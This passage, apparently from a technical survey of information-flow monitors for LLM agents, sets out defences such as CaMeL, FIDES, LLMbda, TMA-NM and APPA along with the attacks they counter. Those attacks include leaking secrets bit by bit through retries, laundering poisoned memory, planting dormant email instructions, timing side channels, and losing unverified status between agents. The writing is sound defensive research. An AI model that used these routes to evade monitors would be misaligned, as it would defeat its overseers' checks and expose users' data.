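Even with the no-high-upgrade rule, each stopped run can reveal one bit, and the total number of bits revealed depends on who may start another run. When a CaMeL plan fails, the planner writes a new one. The retry loop is ordinary Python outside the interpreter and doesn't carry labels from one attempt to the next. Garby and colleagues point out that every attempt starts untainted, even though the new plan depends on an error message from the previous attempt.

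Suppose a customer's balance is a whole number of euros below 1,024, which takes ten binary digits to write. A program outside the interpreter could run ten plans, each of which tests one digit, attempts a forbidden call if the digit is 1, and finishes without making the call if it is 0. The ten outcomes together reveal the balance. The program could then write the balance into an eleventh plan as a constant. Constants in a plan get a public label, so the monitor would let the agent send the balance to Dov.

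CaMeL censors the error messages that return to the planner because information crosses this boundary. Garby and colleagues object that the censorship has no formal guarantee. Censoring the messages also cannot hide the failure itself from a planner that has to try again.

The design of the loop affects how fast it can leak a secret. If a loop retries only after a failure, gives no reason, and stops at the first success, it reveals only the number of failures. With ten attempts allowed, there are eleven possible outcomes, which carry at most about 3.5 bits. If anyone can also restart the loop after a success, or if it reports different kinds of error, it can leak one bit or more per attempt.

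Both leaks matter most when the plan itself may be hostile. CaMeL's planner works from the user's request, so Dov cannot simply ask for a plan that tests the digits of a balance. Garby and colleagues mention a third flaw in a footnote. When a plan inserted an untrusted value into a text template, CaMeL treated the resulting text as trusted. This flaw may be easier to trigger because ordinary plans routinely build messages from templates.

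In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show that running every agent in a group under CaMeL does not protect the group as a whole, because one agent can pass untrusted text to another as part of a trusted instruction. They propose an extension that sends such text through a separate channel. They claim that the extension provides control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can choose among the branches of a plan but cannot add new steps. They call such choices "branch steering" and do not count them as violations. The guarantee therefore allows leaks through a branch, so a company that needs to keep a yes-or-no fact secret cannot rely on it.

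### A harness inside the tracked language

LLMbda deals with the retry leak by removing the boundary. The harness, the code that queries the model and runs its plans, is itself an LLMbda program, so the retry loop follows the same rules as any other loop. An error message that depends on Dov's email carries the email's label into the conversation. When the model replies with code, LLMbda runs it with the conversation's label as the program-counter label, so nothing the code computes can have a lower label. This is a run-time version of the type system's Confinement lemma. It holds for any reply because the proof doesn't depend on how the interpreter turns the model's text into code.

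In a retry loop built directly on these rules, one failure on real data would taint the next plan, and the agent could no longer make a payment that requires trusted input. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, avoids this by practising first. The model writes a plan, and the agent runs it on an invented bank account, with tools that simulate payments and a file reader that always returns the same placeholder. The practice data is all trusted, so the agent can fail and try again without accumulating taint. The model then writes a final version, and the agent runs it once on the real account.

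This also prevents a retry from sending the same payment twice. But the agent cannot repair a plan that fails on real data, and a plan is likely to fail when real records look different from the invented ones. The practice runs do not raise label errors, so a plan can pass every practice run and then stop at a policy check in the live run.

Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean, so their theorems describe the same program that queries the model. To their knowledge, no earlier agent harness has machine-checked security theorems about its own executable code. Proofs about a design alone would not have caught the mistakes in CaMeL's interpreter.

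A model that samples its replies over a network does not fit easily into such a proof, because a function in Lean always returns the same result for the same input. The interpreter therefore takes an extra input called an oracle, a table with one reply for every combination of query number and conversation. Once the table is fixed, the run is deterministic. Garby and colleagues prove that if each reply in the table is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, the results of the runs follow exactly the probability distribution used in the noninterference theorem.

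For example, suppose a program asks the model twice to flip a coin with a 30% chance of heads, then discards the conversations and keeps only the number of heads. The chance of exactly one head is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Adding the probabilities of the paths through the program that lead to one head gives the same result as adding the probabilities of the answer books that do.

The proof still rests on assumptions about everything around the interpreter. In a live run, the model's replies come from a network call that Lean treats as a black box, and the theorem about the interpreter assumes that they are independent draws from the model's probabilities. The theory also places every data source inside the program, but in the tests a layer of Python copied the simulated bank into LLMbda and wrote the results back, and no theorem covers that layer. The tool developer must label the sources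 correctly and put a check at every sensitive sink. For integrity, the unconditional guarantee applies only to plans that never deliberately lower a label.

The theorem does not cover timing, since it compares only the results of runs. CaMeL blocks one timing leak by giving its plans no access to a clock, but this does not stop an observer outside the plan who has their own clock. *PolicySniff* studies such an observer, who shares a graphics processor with the model and times their own computations while the model works on a fixed task. Those timings can vary with the policy text in the model's cache. The observer needs neither hostile code in the plan nor a visible tool call, so a monitor that checks labels at tool calls has nothing to deny.

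## Why taint that only accumulates resists laundering

Laundering means passing restricted data through a transformation that gives it a less restrictive label without authorisation. An attacker could try this through many of an agent's operations, since an agent summarises and translates text, passes it through tools, and may act on a note weeks after writing it. Monotone labels resist laundering through all of these, and the proof takes only a few lines.

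### The invariant

Suppose the monitor follows one rule. Whenever an operation produces z from inputs x₁ to xₙ,

ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ) ⊑ ℓ(z)

An operation's inputs are everything it could have used, so a model call's inputs are the whole conversation. Saving an item and loading it later are also operations.

An item z derives from a source s if a chain of operations leads from s to z, where each operation's output is an input to the next. The claim is that ℓ(s) ⊑ ℓ(z), however long the chain is.

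The proof is by induction on the number of operations. With no operations, z is s itself, and every label may flow to itself. Assume the claim holds for chains of k operations, and let z be the end of a chain of k + 1. The last operation has an input y that derives from s in k operations, so ℓ(s) ⊑ ℓ(y). The rule gives ℓ(y) ⊑ ℓ(z), because ℓ(y) is part of the join. By transitivity, ℓ(s) ⊑ ℓ(z).

This protects every sink. If a tool accepts only data labeled at or below a limit m, and ℓ(s) may not flow to m, then ℓ(z) may not flow to m either, because ℓ(s) ⊑ ℓ(z) ⊑ m would imply ℓ(s) ⊑ m.

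The proof depends on which inputs each operation used, not on what the text says. A paraphrase, a French translation and a one-line summary of Dov's email all carry at least the email's label, because each was produced with the email as an input. Repeating a claim across ten outside pages doesn't help an attacker either, because the pages together are as untrusted as one.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) states the same property, called "Monotonic Taint", for a monitor that keeps a graph of which calls produced which data. The monitor traces a proposed call back to all its ancestors and takes the least trusted label among them. An item's ancestors include all the ancestors of its inputs, so adding steps cannot make the result less restricted. Tracing back also makes it easier for an administrator to correct a source's label, because the next search uses the correction, whereas labels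 already copied forward have to be updated one by one.

### A web page, a note and a later payment

Suppose Ana asks her agent how to pay a new courier. The agent finds an outside web page that lists someone else's account number as the courier's. It saves a note to its long-term memory, in its own words, saying that the courier takes bank transfers and giving the account number. Two weeks later, in a new session, Ana asks the agent to pay the courier's invoice. The agent loads the note and requests a payment to that account.

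Three kinds of defence treat this history differently:

| Step | Content filter | Gate that trusts the agent's notes | Monotone label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the page | No suspicious wording | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Agent writes the note | No suspicious wording | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Memory stores the note | No suspicious wording | Trusted | Untrusted |
| New session loads the note | No suspicious wording | Trusted | Untrusted |
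| Agent requests the payment | Allow | Allow | Deny |

The content filter can't detect the false account number because it looks like a real one. The second gate loses the taint when the agent writes the note, because it records that the agent wrote the text but not what the agent had read. With monotone labels, the page makes the first session's context untrusted. The note takes the context's label, and the memory stores that label with the note, as SPA does for results it keeps between requests. The new session starts trusted, but loading the note makes its context untrusted, so the trust rule denies the payment.

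The monitor would deny the payment even if the account number were correct, because it has no information about whether the page is accurate. Someone with the authority to confirm the number would have to do so.

### Louck's three laundering routes

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways to launder data through an agent's memory. In self-summary, the agent rewrites outside text as its own note, as Ana's agent did. In a trusted-tool echo, a trusted tool returns content that an attacker supplied, as when a company's formatting tool returns a paragraph from Dov's email. In manufactured corroboration, an attacker plants the same claim in several places so that it seems to have independent support.

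Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can use these routes to make data appear more trustworthy. Let D(x) be the label that a defence gives to item x. Louck puts trusted data at the top of the order. With that order reversed, D is malleable if some item x and some sequence of laundering steps τ satisfy

D(τ(x)) ⊏ D(x)

where ⊏ means strictly below. D is non-malleable if D(x) ⊑ D(τ(x)) for every item and every sequence. Non-malleability is therefore the monotone rule applied to three particular transformations.

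Louck's own system is TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). Its monitor fixes an item's origin when the agent stores it, based on the channel the data arrived through and not on the text. Data from the user or a trusted tool may cause a payment or another consequential action, but outside data may not. An agent's note about outside data counts as outside data. So does a trusted tool's output if any of the tool's inputs came from outside, because the monitor cannot look inside the tool. Outside data can gain authority only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user gives fresh approval.

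The monitor keeps origins in a record separate from the stored text, which matters because some memory systems rewrite what they store. Louck tested the monitor with Mem0, a memory system that condenses conversations into short facts and merges duplicates. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the monitor and in none with it.

Louck states three theorems about a small model of agent memory written in the specification language TLA+. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. The TLC model checker explored every state the model could reach. The model counts as secure if no outside item causes a consequential action without the required confirmation or approval.

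- T1 (insufficiency): any gate that decides from content, or from a derivation record that depends on content, is malleable and allows an attack. TLC's example is to store an outside item, paraphrase it and act on it.
- T2 (necessity): the model allows an attack if the monitor does not fix origins when the agent stores data.
- T3 (sufficiency): a gate that uses fixed origins and permits only the stated exceptions is non-malleable and remains secure in all 3,270 reachable states.

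T1 is too strong as stated, because a gate that denies everything is a constant function of content, and nobody can launder data past it. T2 shows that Louck's design fails without one of its parts, but it doesn't rule out a different design that works without that part.

T3 includes the exceptions but covers only a small memory, whereas the induction above covers chains of any length. Louck extends T3 by having TLC start from every state that satisfies a suitable invariant, including unreachable states, and check that each single step preserves the invariant. The argument that this works for any number of slots and sessions is made by hand.

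Paraphrasing is also easy to handle in the formal model, because it changes an item's content and derivation record but not its origin. In a real agent, however, the paraphrase is often a new item, and the monitor has to know that the outside page was in the conversation when the language model wrote the paraphrase.

### How much the 0% result shows

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other classes of defence on eight models, most of them from 2025. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker's action succeeded.

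| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering, average of three routes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation records | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Derivation records blocked manufactured corroboration but not the other two routes. TMA-NM allowed none of the 192 attacks on each route, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2.0% at 95% confidence.

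These figures come from Louck's own benchmark and mostly follow from how Louck defined the defences, which are all fixed rules. The content rule, for example, allows an action if any supporting item looks benign, and laundering is designed to make items look benign. The language model affects only how often the agent attempts the attacker's action. Once the agent attempts it, the rule determines the outcome, so the match Louck reports between theory and measurement is not independent evidence for the theory.

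A rival defense, in which a language model scores each item for malice, could have done better in practice than in theory. In a smaller test on three models, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions, this judge let 25.9% of laundering attacks through at a setting that allowed every legitimate action. At its most permissive setting, it let 55.6% through. Stopping every attack required blocking every legitimate action too. A content judge can reduce the risk considerably, but none of its settings in this test matched TMA-NM.

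The row for labels within one session is the least fair comparison. Louck uses it to represent CaMeL and FIDES, and assumes that everything they load from memory is clean. Stored data therefore carries no taint, and 84% of direct attacks succeed, the same as with no defence. Neither system claimed to protect memory that lasts across sessions. The loop that Costa and colleagues published for FIDES already labels stored data that a tool can write. A builder who treated long-term memory as data of this kind would carry the taint into the next session.

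TMA-NM allowed 100% of legitimate actions that had enough independent confirmation, and it asks the user about the rest. It is less strict than the invariant because it denies an action only if an untrusted item supplied the value that matters, such as the payee's account. In a deployed agent, the monitor would have to determine which stored item that value came from. Louck acknowledges that a model could assemble the value from several fragments in its conversation without the monitor connecting them. A context label would cover that case but would lead to many more denied calls.

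### Rules for memory and files

A simpler design taints the whole session. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) study an attack on an email assistant. A stranger's email leaves a dormant instruction in the agent's memory. When the user later discusses a sensitive subject such as tax or health, the instruction leads the agent to email the user's details to the attacker.

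Their strictest defence has two labels, untainted ⊏ tainted, and four rules:

- P1: a session becomes tainted when the agent calls a tool that reads outside content, or loads a tainted memory entry.
- P2: a tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
- P3: every memory entry takes the label of the session that writes it.
- P4: a tainted session cannot call any tool that sends data out.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the attack succeeds and the later session sends the email. By P4, that session is untainted. But the agent wrote the planted entry after reading the attacker's email, so by P1 and P2 the earlier session was tainted, and by P3 the entry is tainted too. The later session had to load the entry for the attack to work, so by P1 that session is tainted, which is a contradiction.

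Das and colleagues call this a non-interference result, but it is a property of single runs, namely that the agent makes no sending call after the session has become tainted. The attacker's email can still change what the agent sends, though only by stopping a message. Suppose Ana asks her agent to write to her accountant about tax. If the agent loads the attacker's planted entry, P4 blocks the message, which the agent could otherwise have sent.

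The tests covered four kinds of memory, and an automated search refined the attacks against each defence. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded after 100 harmless sessions in 80% to 100% of trials against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory, and in 15% to 85% against GPT-5-mini. Under the four rules, it never succeeded. Limiting each memory entry to 80 characters instead still let the attack succeed in 85% of trials against Gemini when the agent kept its memories in a plain list, because the search found shorter instructions.

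The rules lowered Gemini's average success across seven kinds of task from 99% to 71% when the agent had memory that it searched for relevant passages. Some kinds of task became impossible, including reading the inbox and then replying. Refusing to save anything from a session in which the agent had read email gave the same average, but it stopped the agent from remembering what it had read instead of stopping it from sending.

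An agent can also carry data between sessions in ordinary files. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to these files. Any location the agent writes to inherits the combined labels of everything the agent read before the write. If Ana's agent reads Dov's email and then edits a settings file, the whole file becomes untrusted, even if the edit had nothing to do with the email. A later session that loads the file then receives untrusted data.

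Hempel and colleagues use a finer method for actions that leave the system, because the same rule would send nearly every such action after the first untrusted read to a reviewer. Their monitor compares the values in a request with values the agent has received. An account number counts as trusted only if it matches one from a trusted source, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing. A request counts as carrying secrets if any piece of text from a sensitive source appears in it.

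Rewording can therefore make the monitor too strict about integrity and too lax about confidentiality. If the agent reformats a trusted account number, the monitor fails to recognise it and holds the payment for a decision, which is inconvenient but safe. If the agent writes "nearly a thousand euros" instead of copying a secret balance of 900, the monitor may find no match and release the message. Hempel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that an agent under attack does not deliberately disguise values. The induction does not need this assumption, but it applies only to the part of their system that combines labels, not the part that compares text.

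### Wrong labels and unseen paths

The invariant also preserves a wrong label, as with the mislabelled customer record earlier. Louck's guarantees all assume that the monitor identifies each channel correctly. According to Louck, requiring two independent sources limits the damage if an attacker takes over a trusted tool. In tests on three models, an attack that needed confirmation failed when the attacker controlled one confirming source but succeeded in 67% of runs when the attacker controlled two.

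That protection applies only to values that came from untrusted data. Louck's published algorithm immediately allows an action if no untrusted item supplied the value. If the compromised tool supplies the false account number itself, the monitor labels the number as trusted and does not require a second source.

The induction also assumes that the monitor records every operation. A monitor that checks tool calls may record only a request to run a script, while the script reads one file, writes another and contacts a server. Without a record of which files the script used, the monitor can't give the output the right label.

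Hempel and colleagues address this by running the agent in a small virtual machine and placing the monitor at its boundary. Reads and writes in the user's working folder, and requests to outside servers, must all cross the boundary, whether a tool or a script caused them. This adds about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 per network request. Their security benchmarks did not test the boundary, because the tools were only simulated and an adapter translated the simulated calls into events for the monitor. The design also treats the connection to the model's provider as internal and does not address covert channels, such as signals in the timing of requests.

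### Status lost between agents

A label protects data only if it stays with the data. When several agents share a task, one may retrieve a secret, another rewrite it and a third send it out, and no step looks wrong on its own. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of taints for each step and copies them whenever one agent delegates to another, sends it a message, or rewrites or summarises its text. Only an explicit release rule can remove a taint.

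Across four benchmarks, harmful tasks succeeded 69.3% of the time without a defence and 12.7% with SafeFlow. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven kinds of taint pass between agents, the rate rose to 22.8%. The final check still had the list of risky actions, but it could no longer connect some of them to the secrets they used. SafeFlow still fails partly because a language model assigns the initial taints. If the model misses a risk, copying the taints accurately won't add it later.

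The loss is greater when the status is part of the text. Suppose one agent writes "(unverified) Ana's manager has approved this", a second agent shortens the note, and a third reads only "approved". Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measured how often this happens without an attacker. Five models compressed notes for memory, and 36% to 90% of the notes, depending on the model, lost the unverified status entirely.

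Hu then ran a full chain in which one model summarised a request, another compressed it for memory and a third, the approver, decided whether to allow the action. With the warning intact, the approver allowed at most 5% of risky actions. After the summary and compression, the three models tested in that role allowed 57% to 81%. These were fairly small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to leading systems.

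Hu replaced the summariser with one that kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but the final model still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. The new summariser often moved the warning to the end, away from the claim it qualified. Telling the final model to insist on verification worked for some models, but others still approved unverified requests or began refusing legitimate ones. Hu recommends storing the claim's verification status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build such a system. A monitor's label already has that form, provided that every agent in the chain passes it on and the final check reads the label directly.

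### What a refusal reveals

A denied call returns no data, so a monitor that labels only returned data has nothing to label. The agent still learns that the call failed. If it tries to open a customer's legal file and gets "access denied" instead of "no such file", it can infer that the file exists. It could then tell Dov that the customer is in a dispute, in a message with no recorded connection to the file. A series of such refusals could show an outsider which customers have legal files.

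Chinaei proposes recording each denial in the graph and linking it to the next tool call, as if the denial had been one of that call's inputs. The link is based on timing because nobody can tell whether the denial influenced the model. The monitor denies any call linked to an earlier denial in this way. In the published algorithm, the new denial would then be linked to the following call, so one denial could block the rest of the session. Chinaei tested the system on only three constructed scenarios, including one attack of this kind, which it blocked.

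In that scenario, the monitor blocks a read of a protected file based on the file's name, before contacting the tool that would open it. The refusal would be the same if the file did not exist, so it reveals the company's policy but nothing about the file. A denial leaks a secret only when the verdict or its explanation depends on protected data. A builder can avoid much of this leak by making the decision before any lookup and using the same message for every refusal. If the decision has to use protected data, the denial message should carry that data's label into the conversation, as error messages do in LLMbda.

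## Keeping the agent usable without lowering a label

Anything that enters an agent's conversation, even a denial message, can raise the context label but cannot lower it. This stops laundering, but it also causes label creep, in which labels gradually rise as the agent works until the monitor denies most useful actions. When Costa and colleagues turned on policy checks for an ordinary agent loop, its completion rate on workplace chat tasks fell from 93% to 20%, with no attacker present.

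Some of those denials are unavoidable, because untrusted text could have influenced the call. Others happen only because the agent loaded text the model did not need to read. A builder can avoid many of these by controlling what the model reads and when.

### How many times a label can rise

In a finite lattice, the context label can rise only a limited number of times. In the four-element lattice, it can rise at most twice from (trusted, public), because each rise changes at least one of the label's two parts and each part can change only once. Reading a stranger's web page and then a payroll file raises the label to the top in two steps, while reading a stranger's confidential email does so in one.

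Kravchenko and colleagues prove by counting that a label can rise only a limited number of times. With three readers and two trust levels, they count the readers the label excludes and add one if the label is untrusted. This count starts at zero, increases by at least one with every rise, and cannot exceed 3 + 1 = 4, so the label can rise at most four times. With r readers and t trust levels, the limit is r + (t − 1) rises.

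If the three readers are Ana, Ben and Dov, the agent can reach the limit by reading four documents. Dov's email makes the context untrusted, the customer record excludes Dov, a legal file that only Ana may read excludes Ben, and a file that Ana may not read excludes her too. An agent working for Ana should never open the last file, so in practice its limit is three.

After the context's label rises for the last time, the agent can keep reading without losing any more permissions, but it cannot regain those it has lost. Suppose the monitor denies a call because the context is untrusted or because the recipient is not among the context's permitted readers. Further reading can only raise the label or leave it unchanged, so gathering more information, a sensible response to most errors, cannot make the call pass the check.

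### Passing data on without reading it

Ana's agent can forward an email without reading it. When the program labels individual variables, the planner can pass on the name of the variable that holds the email, and the context label stays the same because the planner has read nothing new.

FIDES hides only the parts of a tool result that would raise the context label. The program works through the result's structure from the top. If a part's label is not allowed to flow to the current context label, the program stores the part and its label under a new variable name and gives the planner only that name. For an inbox, the planner might receive authenticated sender addresses and dates, with variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. If the context is already untrusted, the program shows another untrusted email with the same readers in full, because it would not raise the label.

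The visible parts can still steer the agent, so their labels must be right. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password without opening the hidden description. The monitor allowed the change because the context was still trusted. That decision was correct under the test's labels, which treated amounts as trusted. On a real account, whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so a bank might label incoming amounts differently.

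Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to Ben. An ordinary loop would read the emails, which would make its request to send the summary untrusted. Hiding the emails in a variable does not help if the planner has to open it to write the summary.

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed a solution in 2023 called the dual-LLM pattern, the division between a planner and a quarantined model that CaMeL also uses. In FIDES, Ana's task takes three requests:

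| Planner's request | What ordinary code does | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read the last three emails | Stores them as `emails`, with the label untrusted | The name `emails` |
| Have the quarantined model summarise `emails` | Expands `emails` into the text, runs the model and stores its answer as `summary`, also untrusted | The name `summary` |
| Send `summary` to Ben | Expands `summary`, checks the labels and sends the message | A name for the confirmation |

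The context stays trusted. Even the confirmation goes into a variable, because a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments. Ana herself supplied the request to send and Ben's address, so they are trusted too. The company still needs a rule that accepts an untrusted message body, and the reader rule still requires that Ben be allowed to read all three emails.

One of the emails could instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which Ben would then receive. The pattern protects the choice of tool and recipient but not the content of the message. A company can also require the message body to be trusted, but the monitor would then deny this task.

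### When the next step depends on the data

Suppose instead that Ana asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer complete it whatever the data contain. The calls may refer to earlier results by name. Summarising the emails for Ben is therefore data-independent. The calendar task is data-dependent because whether the agent should create an entry depends on what the emails contain.

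An agent that only hides data from its planner cannot reliably complete a data-dependent task. A deterministic planner that sees the same variable names whatever the emails contain makes the same requests every time. If those requests always completed the task, one fixed sequence would work for all data, and the task would be data-independent. A planner that samples its replies may sometimes guess correctly, but the same argument applies to every possible outcome of its random choices, so it cannot always succeed. Adding a quarantined model does not change this if its answers also stay hidden from the planner.

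Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by hand. Only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the workplace chat tasks. Most of the data-independent tasks needed a quarantined model.

For a data-dependent task, the planner has to learn something about the data. FIDES lets it open a variable, which raises the context label. This is fine if the remaining steps are all harmless, such as answering Ana's question. Otherwise, a builder can show the planner only a yes or no, but must deliberately decide to trust that answer. A plan written as a program, as in CaMeL, can branch on a hidden value, but the program-counter label then restricts the calls inside the branch.

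Fixed steps do not guarantee success either. In SPA's invoice example, hiding the invoice would keep the request trusted, but a rule that requires trusted arguments would still deny the payment because the account number is untrusted. The policies in Costa and colleagues' tests did not check whether arguments were trusted, so hiding looks more useful there than it would be under stricter rules.

### Reading in a conversation the agent discards

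Another way to keep taint away from the planner is to let a model read the data in a separate conversation and then discard that conversation. LLMbda, a language designed by Garby and colleagues, does this with `fork` and `clear`. A quarantined model is a short function that forks the conversation, clears the copy, asks a question there and returns the reply.

FIDES and CaMeL build the separation between planner and quarantined model into their architecture, while an LLMbda program can control what the model reads for each query. In one example, a program gives the model detailed instructions for extracting UK postcodes, then forks the conversation once for each of three addresses. Each copy keeps the instructions but contains only one address. If the addresses had different readers, each postcode would carry only the restrictions of its own address.

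When the program clears a conversation, the empty conversation takes the program-counter label, so it starts as secret if a secret determined whether the program cleared it. If the program puts an untrusted reply from a fork into a prompt in the main conversation, that conversation becomes untrusted too. To avoid this, the program has to keep the reply in a variable, as FIDES does.

Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, applies the same idea to trial and error by practising on an invented bank account. But the agent cannot learn from practice what exists only in the real data. Three of the sixteen banking tasks in the tests require it to read a file and perform a protected action based on the contents. Garby and colleagues found these tasks impossible unless the plan deliberately relabelled some of the data as trusted.

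### Planning with the labels in mind

A planner that does not know the policy can raise the context label unnecessarily. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user named a chat channel, but the agent listed all the channels and tainted its context. The order of steps also matters. Ana's agent can send Dov an acknowledgement before it opens the customer record, but not afterwards.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that gives the planner this information. Each tool's description states whether the tool has consequential effects, sends data out, or is always allowed. Prudentia also gives the planner its current context label. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner is instructed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents, and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

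In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The planner noted that after reading the hidden calendar descriptions and email, it would only have to report information. It therefore opened them without asking for approval and finished the task in a tainted context.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse hidden text (mark it as trusted) when opening it would otherwise block later steps. If an email contains ten jobs that each need a protected call, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. The planner chooses whether to ask for an endorsement or accept the taint, but the monitor's checks stay the same. A bad plan can therefore waste the user's time or fail the task, but it cannot make the monitor accept a forbidden call.

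Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy by how often an agent needs a person. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of interventions it needs, each an approval or an endorsement. They report two measures:

- The intervention load is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks that the agent completes.
- The completion rate at k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

Earlier studies often compared a protected agent at k = 0 with an unprotected one at unlimited k. That comparison counts the tasks that protection blocks but ignores the approvals that an unprotected agent would need in careful use. Kolluri and colleagues therefore required the ordinary agent to get approval for every consequential call. With GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, the averages over five runs of AgentDojo were:

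| Agent | Completed without intervention | Completed with unlimited interventions | Intervention load |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary loop | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Loop with a context label | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels alone reduced approvals without reducing the share of tasks completed, because the monitor could identify some consequential calls as safe. Hiding data and planning around the labels increased the share of tasks the agent could finish by itself. The first column measures progress without endorsements, since each endorsement counts as an intervention.

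The benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without intervention, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, and its load was three times that of FIDES. Load excludes failed tasks, so it can make a weak agent look good. The measurements assume that a person would approve every request in a successful run, and they don't count approvals that a company wants for reasons other than security.

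Planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, the average cost per task, depending on the type of task, was 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the loop with a context label, 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES, and 3.9 to 6.3 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia hid everything that other users had written. No attack succeeded with any of four models, and no task needed approval. Completion rates matched or exceeded those of the ordinary agent, which was often distracted by injected instructions. But the user only asked to post a comment or upvote a post, so every task was data-independent and the planner never had to open a variable.

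### Finding a way around a block

Even a careful planner will sometimes request a call that the monitor denies. In most designs, the agent then has to guess what to do next. APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, instead returns a list of steps that could make the call possible.

The monitor checks for label creep before it runs a tool. It computes c ⊔ d, where c is the context label and d is the label the tool declares for its result. If this is higher than c, the agent must explicitly accept the rise or read the data somewhere else. The monitor checks the label again when the result arrives, because a tool may return data that is more restricted than it declared.

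This early check also covers tools that read and send in one step. Suppose a tool opens a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. The context may still be public before the call, so a monitor that checks only c would allow the call and raise the label only after the email was sent. APPA checks c ⊔ d, which excludes the lawyer, so it denies the call before the tool opens the ledger.

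The agent can avoid raising the parent's label by running the reading step in a child branch, which starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and label. If the branch kept the text but started with a lower label, it could use that text without the restrictions the parent's label imposes. LLMbda can start a cleared conversation with a lower label because it also removes the text.

In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tasks, the agent must answer a public forum thread about slow software deployments and then file an internal ticket. If it reads the thread in its main conversation, the context becomes untrusted and the monitor denies the ticket. APPA can read the thread and post the reply in a child branch, then file the ticket from the parent, because the user has already specified what to ask for in the ticket.

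If the agent abandons the branch, the parent's label does not change, but if the branch returns a value to the parent's conversation, the parent's label normally rises to include the value's label. Abandoning a branch does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. All branches share one log of completed actions, so an agent limited to one release cannot send a second copy from another branch.

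A branch helps only before the parent has read the data. Once the parent's label is too high, only an exception for that call or an approved transformation of the data can satisfy the check. A block that concerns the order of actions is easier to clear. For example, if company policy requires a clearance ticket before the agent emails contract terms, APPA reports that the ticket is missing, and the agent can file it and try again.

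APPA finds these routes by searching the combinations of labels and completed actions that its registered tools and rules can produce. The number of combinations is finite, so the search either finds a route or shows that none exists under the registered rules. It cannot account for changes outside its model, such as an administrator giving someone access to a file.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks they designed to exercise these features. Across three models, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. With the checks off, the same agent completed 90% to 92.5%, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 35.5% of runs. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Luna, removing child branches reduced completion from 88% to 56.5%, and removing the suggested remedies reduced it to 35%. These figures include tasks in which the agent used exceptions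 or approved transformations, so they do not measure how much it could do with unchanged labels alone.

On AgentThreatBench, an outside benchmark of 24 tasks, APPA stopped every attack but completed only 64% to 77% of runs, compared with 83% to 98% for unprotected agents. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since three memory tasks usually failed because a correct answer lacked an exact phrase. On Bench-Corp, APPA did much better than two configurations based on FIDES, but this is weak evidence about the underlying designs because the policies Kravchenko and colleagues wrote for those configurations left out several of the rules that the tasks tested.

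Kravchenko and colleagues did not use AgentDojo because, they argue, current models already resist its attacks and its tasks end with a single action, which leaves no later use for a clean context. The second claim is too strong, because that single action may itself need a clean context. In Kolluri and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-5, FIDES completed more tasks without intervention than the loop with only a context label.

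## Lowering a label on purpose

Some tasks require sending data where its label forbids, so they fail however well the agent plans. Suppose Ana's company lets staff tell a customer's registered contact whether the account is in good standing, and Dov is that contact. The answer comes from a record that only Ana and Ben may read, so the reader rule blocks sending it to Dov. Declassification deliberately lowers the confidentiality part of a label. Here it changes the answer's label from (trusted, {Ana, Ben}) to (trusted, {Ana, Ben, Dov}).

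Endorsement deliberately lowers the integrity part of a label. The customer's name comes from Dov's untrusted email, so a lookup that uses the name returns a record labeled untrusted. Ordinary code can check the name against the list of customers for whom Dov is a registered contact and relabel it as trusted if it matches. If the lookup request is also trusted, the record keeps its trusted label.

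Both operations break the monotone rule, so the proof that rules out laundering no longer covers anything derived from the relabelled value. The builder needs other conditions to limit what an attacker can do with an exception.

### Robust declassification and transparent endorsement
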